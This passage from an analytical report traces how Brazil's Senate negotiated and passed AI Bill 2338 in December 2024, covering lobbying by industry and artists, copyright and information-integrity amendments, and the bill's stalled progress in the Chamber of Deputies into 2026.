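The creative industries began lobbying early. In an April letter to senators (Pro-Música Brasil, 2024), they asked that developers get permission before using protected works to build AI tools, and pay for the works they use. They also wanted the law to deny intellectual property protection to AI-generated content.

Gomes's text allowed text and data mining without the copyright owner's permission only if the developer had obtained the works lawfully, had no commercial purpose and did not mainly aim to reproduce them. The use also had to be limited to what was necessary and could not unjustifiably harm the owner's economic interests. In other cases the owner could forbid it. Commercial developers would have to disclose the protected works they used and pay for them.

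ABES called the bill's training rules the most restrictive in the world and said they could force companies to remove what models had already learned. Twenty-two associations sent the committee a joint letter on 3 December, Brasscom's *Por regras equilibradas de direitos autorais e pela competitividade do Brasil* (2024). The signatories represented software companies, data centres, seed producers and garlic growers, among others, but CNI did not sign. They asked senators to delete the copyright rules or, failing that, to declare training lawful unless a rights holder opted out. They argued that otherwise models would learn less Brazilian Portuguese and that farmers, among others, would get worse tools.

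The industry associations' best argument was the comparison with other countries. Japan and Singapore broadly permit training on copyrighted works, and the EU lets copyright owners opt out, so a developer had reason to train its models outside Brazil. But the associations gave no estimate of what paying copyright owners would cost, so it is hard to judge their claim that the rules would make training in Brazil unviable.

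The artists had better-known advocates. On 5 December Randolfe Rodrigues read out names from a letter supporting Gomes's report, including Gilberto Gil, Caetano Veloso, Chico Buarque and the actress Fernanda Torres. BNamericas reported that more than 600 creators and cultural organisations supported the bill. Humberto Costa compared creative work to the iron used in the metal industry, arguing that companies should pay for their raw material. Paula Guedes of Coalizão Direitos na Rede told Brasil de Fato that digital artists were already losing work to AI.

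The recorded music industry also backed this campaign. Pro-Música Brasil's *Mercado fonográfico defende a criatividade humana* (2024) described how the record producers' association signed a letter to the Senate and worked with an international federation that was coordinating the industry's response to AI. Gomes also received suggestions from the sector.

Marcos Rogério told the committee that he agreed with protecting creators but thought the AI bill was the wrong place to do it. Brazil already had a special law on copyright. If the AI law also regulated the subject, he argued, courts would have to decide whether the newer law or the more specialised one prevailed, and the uncertainty would weaken the protection that artists wanted. He proposed amending the copyright law through an urgent bill that Congress could pass alongside the AI bill.

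The risk of conflicting laws was real, but Congress could have reduced it by stating in the AI bill how the two laws fit together. Moving the artists' protections to a separate bill would have taken them out of a text that was about to pass, leaving the artists with only his promise of quick action. He also differed from Pontes, whose test for what belonged in the bill would have kept in rules on the data that AI systems use.

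Gomes kept the copyright chapter. On 5 December he accepted one copyright amendment from Efraim Filho in full and seven others in part, including one from Marcos Rogério. He said only that the changes balanced the interests of the affected sectors.

### How much is known about the lobbying

Industry groups made much of their case in public. CNI, ABES, Conselho Digital (which large technology companies fund) and the AI industry's association all had speakers at the 1 July hearing, according to Senado Federal's transcript. A CNI lawyer spoke at another committee hearing, on self-regulation and good practice, according to Senado Federal. The industry ministry told Núcleo that CNI had taken its proposals to the ministry and directly to the Senate, and that the proposals "were not fully accepted".

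Viana and Gomes confirmed on 9 July that direct bargaining had also taken place. Viana complained that "this confederation" had presented ten points and obtained nine, and that the tenth had then become a controversy. Gomes said the committee could not grant a group nine points out of ten and then see it attack the whole work in a public statement. Neither named the group, but Viana was answering Izalci, who had just cited CNI. Their accounts are strong evidence of access and influence because the two men ran the negotiations, but they did not list the ten points.

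On 2 December ABES asked the committee to remove recommendation algorithms from the high-risk list and either delete Article 15 or state that only a specific law could restore them to the list. It also wanted references to information integrity and free expression removed from Articles 31 and 42. Marcos Rogério's Amendments 153, 154 and 157, filed the same day, had much the same aims. The overlap shows a common agenda but does not establish who drafted what, and Rogério had been criticising the bill's treatment of online networks since July.

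Laércio Oliveira and Mecias de Jesus filed amendments to Article 25 with the same operative sentence and the same opening to their justifications. Both amendments made suppliers and developers responsible for impact assessments and did not mention companies that only use AI. This would suit a manufacturer that buys AI systems at least as well as a technology company that sells them. The senators may have used an outside draft, or one office may have copied the other.

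Martins reported a similar pattern after a Brazilian delegation visited Washington in March 2024 and met executives from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with officials and think tanks. Two senators from the delegation, whom she did not name, then filed dozens of amendments, some with identical wording. Senator Chico Rodrigues, probably describing the same trip, told the committee that he had travelled to Pittsburgh and Washington with Pontes, Esperidião Amin, Sergio Moro and Jorge Seif, but he mentioned only talks with American authorities in the field. He did not list Oliveira or Mecias de Jesus among the travellers, so the trip alone may not explain the shared texts.

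The most serious allegation, that technology companies were drafting amendments for senators, has the weakest support. Sources in the Senate told Núcleo this was "common knowledge", but Núcleo did not name them or identify any amendment written this way. It asked for the visitor lists for 3 to 5 December, but the Senate refused, saying visitors' names were protected personal data. The Chamber of Deputies answers similar requests. Aos Fatos' *How Big Tech Lobbying Shaped Brazilian Lawmakers’ Positions on AI Rules* later counted at least 83 visits by big tech lobbyists to the Chamber between May and October 2025, but this count is not evidence of what happened in the Senate in 2024.

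In a later Núcleo investigation, published in Agência Pública's *The block party* (2025), Rafael Zanatta of Data Privacy Brasil said that lobbyists in Brazil write texts that parliamentary aides then present, but he was speaking about lobbying in general, not this bill. The investigation used LinkedIn to identify 75 government relations staff at 15 technology companies, two-thirds of whom had worked in government. It did not count people employed by associations, although associations did much of the visible lobbying on the AI bill.

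The companies had fought the fake news bill far more openly. Google criticised it on its Brazilian homepage and hired former president Michel Temer to lobby against it, while Meta bought full-page newspaper advertisements. Agência Pública also found that the companies had made hundreds of visits to members of Congress, sponsored events and supported seemingly independent campaigns. On the AI bill, the companies worked through associations, law firms and lobbying groups. Martins thought they had changed tactics because the earlier campaign had damaged their reputations. The AI bill also affected banks, hospitals and factories, so broad business associations had their own reasons to take the lead.

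Business groups split over the final text, which the banking federation Febraban backed and ABES still opposed. On 5 December Gomes thanked CNI for indicating "convergence" with the text, although he had not mentioned it in the long list of contributors he read out a week earlier. CNI had not obtained everything it wanted. In a 2025 presentation published by the Câmara dos Deputados, the lower house, it again asked for a law that excluded low- and medium-risk applications and for copyright changes that would let developers train AI on Brazilian works.

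## The December 2024 votes and the bill's course in the Chamber of Deputies

The committee took 78 minutes to debate and approve Gomes's report on the morning of 5 December. Viana called a symbolic vote, which does not record how each senator voted, because the two sides had already agreed to pass the text. Nobody asked for a separate vote on any amendment.

Senators had filed 198 amendments by then and withdrawn four. Senado Federal's log lists the ones Gomes accepted at each stage:

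| Version of the report | Accepted in full | Accepted in part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 July | 21 | 20 | 41 |
| 28 November | 26 | 29 | 55 |
| 3 December | 26 | 58 | 83 |
| 5 December | 27 | 58 | 84 |

The December totals count Amendment 183 once, although Gomes put it in both columns. Part of the increase after November was a correction to the record. According to Senado Federal's transcript, Gomes told the committee that he had taken up some amendments earlier without saying so, and these account for 16 of the additions. Another 18 came from the 47 amendments that senators had filed on Monday 2 December, so more than a third of that batch entered the text, at least in part, within three days.

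### The agreement on information integrity

Senators settled the wording on information integrity before the committee voted on 5 December, rather than on the floor five days later. Gomes's list of 3 December included Amendment 153, the main amendment on the subject. The only one he added over the next two days was Amendment 157, which reserved rules on online content for a specific law. Rogério Marinho, a Liberal Party leader, told the Senate later on 5 December that he and Marcos Rogério had been working on the text with Gomes until minutes before the committee's vote. His account is in the transcript of that day's floor session, Senado Federal's *174ª Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária* (2024).

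Under the agreement, the opposition obtained Article 77 and the deletions on platforms, new high-risk uses and generative AI, while government senators kept information integrity as a principle of the law.

The two sides described the changes differently. Randolfe Rodrigues told Brasil de Fato that Gomes had removed a "somewhat confusing" provision for the sake of unity and that the principle was intact. Marcos Rogério said that the text had improved in his view, although some points still needed care. Randolfe was right that the principle survived, but he understated the extent of the cuts. Gomes had deleted several provisions, and Randolfe himself had told the committee that he wanted to contest Amendments 153 and 157 on the floor.

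The committee's other speakers mostly praised Gomes. Izalci Lucas thanked him for accepting ten amendments and said his concerns about limits on innovation had been met. Rodrigo Cunha of Podemos complained that Gomes had rejected most of his amendments.

Humberto Costa regretted that the bill lacked a right to human review when an algorithm disciplines or dismisses a worker. He said that app workers were already losing their accounts without knowing why, and that software could be set to hire only white applicants. Gomes had rejected amendments on this issue because he thought the text already gave minimum guarantees and the executive should develop the policy.

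### Five more days

Pacheco had put the bill on the floor agenda for the same day. The committee approved two requests for urgency, one from Randolfe and one from Rogério Carvalho, so that the Senate could vote at once. Several senators who had not sat on the committee objected.

Esperidião Amin supported urgency but wanted a debate to clear up doubts. Plínio Valério of the PSDB opposed voting on such an important matter with only 51 of the 81 senators registered as present. Eduardo Girão of Novo, a small free-market party, asked for two weeks, saying that most senators had not taken part in the committee and that he had not yet seen the new text. Magno Malta of the Liberal Party agreed with Amin and Girão.

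Pacheco proposed a compromise in which the Senate would approve urgency for the bill that day and vote on it the following Tuesday, 10 December. Randolfe accepted the date but complained of a movement to delay the bill, and said its real aim was to prevent any regulation of AI. Jorge Seif of the Liberal Party denied this. He said that party leaders had just made a series of changes and that he needed to read a bill before voting on it.

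Seif had the better case on this point. When Pacheco announced the bill on the floor, he read a list of accepted amendments that matched Gomes's report of 3 December and left out 157. If the Senate's president was working from an outdated list, other senators could reasonably ask for a few days. Randolfe's complaint was stronger against the longer delay that Girão wanted, since every senator had been free to attend the committee for more than a year.

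The opposition was divided over delaying the bill. Damares Alves of Republicanos, a former minister under Bolsonaro, said she was in a hurry because children needed protection from AI. Carvalho used her argument to ask Gomes to restore a high-risk category for large-scale distribution of content on services that attract minors. Gomes had rejected a similar amendment that morning and did not take up the request.

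Liberal Party senators who had negotiated the text defended it to party colleagues who had not. Marcos Rogério explained that Marinho had sent him, Izalci and Marcos Pontes to the committee, and that each had focused on a different area, in his case freedom of expression. Marinho thought three or four days was a reasonable time for reading and promised opposition senators a technical note on what had changed.

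Gomes also accepted the postponement. He said both camps had arrived on the floor sufficiently annoyed, which he took as a good sign. He estimated that 70% of the colleagues who had discussed the bill with him or circulated news about it since the previous day were wrong about it.

After the Senate approved urgency, Girão tried once more to delay the vote, arguing that the rules required it to wait until the second ordinary session, on Wednesday. Pacheco replied that the Senate often waived this interval by agreement, and he recorded Girão's vote against urgency.

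### The floor amendments

Senators filed 45 more amendments, numbered 200 to 244, between 5 and 10 December. Amin wrote 30 of them and withdrew 14. The Liberal Party filed only one, Carlos Portinho's Amendment 229.

Gomes recommended that the Senate reject all 31 that remained. Senado Federal's transcript of 10 December shows how far they pulled in opposite directions:

| Amendments | Aim | Gomes's reason for rejection |
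|---|---|---|
| 201 (Amin) | Remove all mentions of information integrity | The committee had already debated the matter and kept the principle |
| 217 and 218 (Costa) | Restore the deleted provisions on platforms and information integrity | The committee had decided to delete them, and the platform provision was too generic |
| 216 (Costa) | Guarantee human review when automated decisions punish or dismiss workers | The text already gave minimum guarantees |
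| 223 (Mecias de Jesus) | Remove public participation from impact assessments | The rules on assessments were already much more flexible |
| 239 (Amin, in part) and 244 (Girão) | Limit powers that they thought too concentrated | Some economic activities had no regulator of their own |
| 200, 219, 220, 221, 225 and 229 | Change or delete the copyright rules | The committee had already balanced the interests involved |

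The Liberal Party's last formal challenge to the bill was a request for a separate vote on Amendment 229, which concerned copyright rather than censorship. Gomes did not say whether the amendment would have changed the copyright rules or deleted them. The request fits what Marcos Rogério had told the committee on 5 December, when he said he was pleased with the changes on speech but expected the Senate to return to copyright on the floor.

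The Workers' Party made a similar request for Amendment 243, by Carvalho and others, as did the Progressistas for Amin's Amendment 239. All three parties withdrew their requests on 10 December, which Gomes said was part of the agreement to postpone the vote. He argued that nobody would lose by it, because the Chamber of Deputies could improve the bill and the Senate would discuss it again in the first half of 2025. The agreement kept the committee's text from being reopened in either direction and left the Senate without a separate vote on copyright.

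### The vote of 10 December

Girão asked again for a delay as the Senate took up the bill. He had gathered enough signatures to request a thematic debate, a special session with outside speakers, and suggested holding it the following Monday and voting on the Tuesday. He proposed 11 organisations:

- **Technology and data centres:** ABES, Brasscom, the data centre association, the AI industry's association, Conselho Digital and the digital economy chamber Camara-e.net.
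- **Other business:** CNI, the São Paulo commerce federation, the competitiveness group MBC, the agribusiness association and CropLife Brasil, which represents agricultural technology companies.

Girão said others could be added, but his list contained no artists, trade unions or digital rights groups. It would have given several of the bill's business critics another hearing just before the vote.

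Pacheco refused. He said the commission of jurists had held 12 public hearings and the committee 14, and that the Senate had already held a thematic debate on 11 June. He reminded Girão that he had postponed the vote the previous week to give senators time to read the report. Gomes added that the organisations had been heard at least five times and could speak again while the bill was in the Chamber.

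Supporters also watched from the gallery, where Randolfe pointed out a group of artists that included the singers Marina Sena and Paula Fernandes and the actor Paulo Betti. Congresso em Foco reported that a group led by the businesswoman Paula Lavigne had met Pacheco and Randolfe to defend copyright protection.

The Senate approved the bill by symbolic vote. Congresso em Foco named three opponents: Girão, Cleitinho (Republicanos) and Bolsonaro's former vice-president, Hamilton Mourão (Republicanos). Senado Federal's log also lists Magno Malta of the Liberal Party. The log has no count of those in favour, so it doesn't show how many of Malta's party colleagues actively supported the bill and how many simply let it pass.

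A substitute text needs a second round in the Senate. No senator proposed an amendment at that stage, so the Senate adopted the text without another vote. It also closed seven other AI bills that it had been considering alongside Bill 2338.

### What passed, and how others judged it

The Senate made only one drafting change to the committee's substitute, in Article 44. The approved bill therefore kept the copyright chapter and the principle of information integrity, but recommendation algorithms stayed off the high-risk list and the preliminary risk assessment remained voluntary.

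Gomes said the text was neither left-wing nor right-wing but belonged to humanity. When he presented it to the committee, he thanked Febraban, CNI, Fiesp (the São Paulo industry federation), CNSaúde (the health confederation), broadcasters, the cultural sector and Coalizão Direitos na Rede.

Digital rights groups supported the bill even though it had lost provisions they wanted. Paula Guedes of Coalizão Direitos na Rede told Brasil de Fato that approval was urgent. In a statement on 3 December, Data Privacy Brasil backed the November version as a balance between innovation and rights, despite what it called setbacks for workers and for the constitutional protection against automation. That statement came before the final concessions, so it does not show that the group accepted them.

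The large platforms won the change they wanted most. After the committee's vote, Congresso em Foco's *Senado deixa votação de projeto que regulamenta inteligência artificial para próxima semana* (2024) reported that their main worry had been the provision on internet companies' AI systems, which they had lobbied intensely against. The software companies in ABES, by contrast, still opposed the bill.

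### The bill in the Chamber

The Senate attached the revised text on 19 December but did not send the bill to the Chamber until 17 March 2025, 97 days after the vote. The log does not include a reason for the gap, which included the summer recess. Gomes had hoped the bill would return to the Senate by mid-2025.

Aguinaldo Ribeiro of the Progressistas became the bill's rapporteur in the Chamber. Lobbying continued there, and CNI renewed the requests on lower-risk systems and copyright that the Senate had refused.

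A vote seemed close in June 2026. In *IA, maioridade penal e Banco Central estarão no centro da agenda*, Sobreira (2026) listed AI among the main subjects before Congress in the week of 7 June. Two days later the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. Ribeiro was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Motta also said the bill could advance only after talks with the Senate.

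Motta had a practical reason to want an agreement, since a bill changed by the Chamber must go back to the Senate, which can accept the changes or restore its own version. Gomes had defended the July 2024 postponement on similar grounds.

Ribeiro had not finished his report by 9 June 2026, so the Chamber had neither confirmed nor reversed the Senate's concessions. Brazil still had no general AI law 18 months after the Senate's vote, a far longer delay than the opposition had obtained in the Senate. Deputies could still put recommendation algorithms back on the high-risk list or remove Article 77, as Workers' Party senators had wanted. They could also narrow the law's scope and weaken the copyright chapter, as CNI had asked. The June reports are too early to show whether the Chamber had returned to the bill by December 2026.
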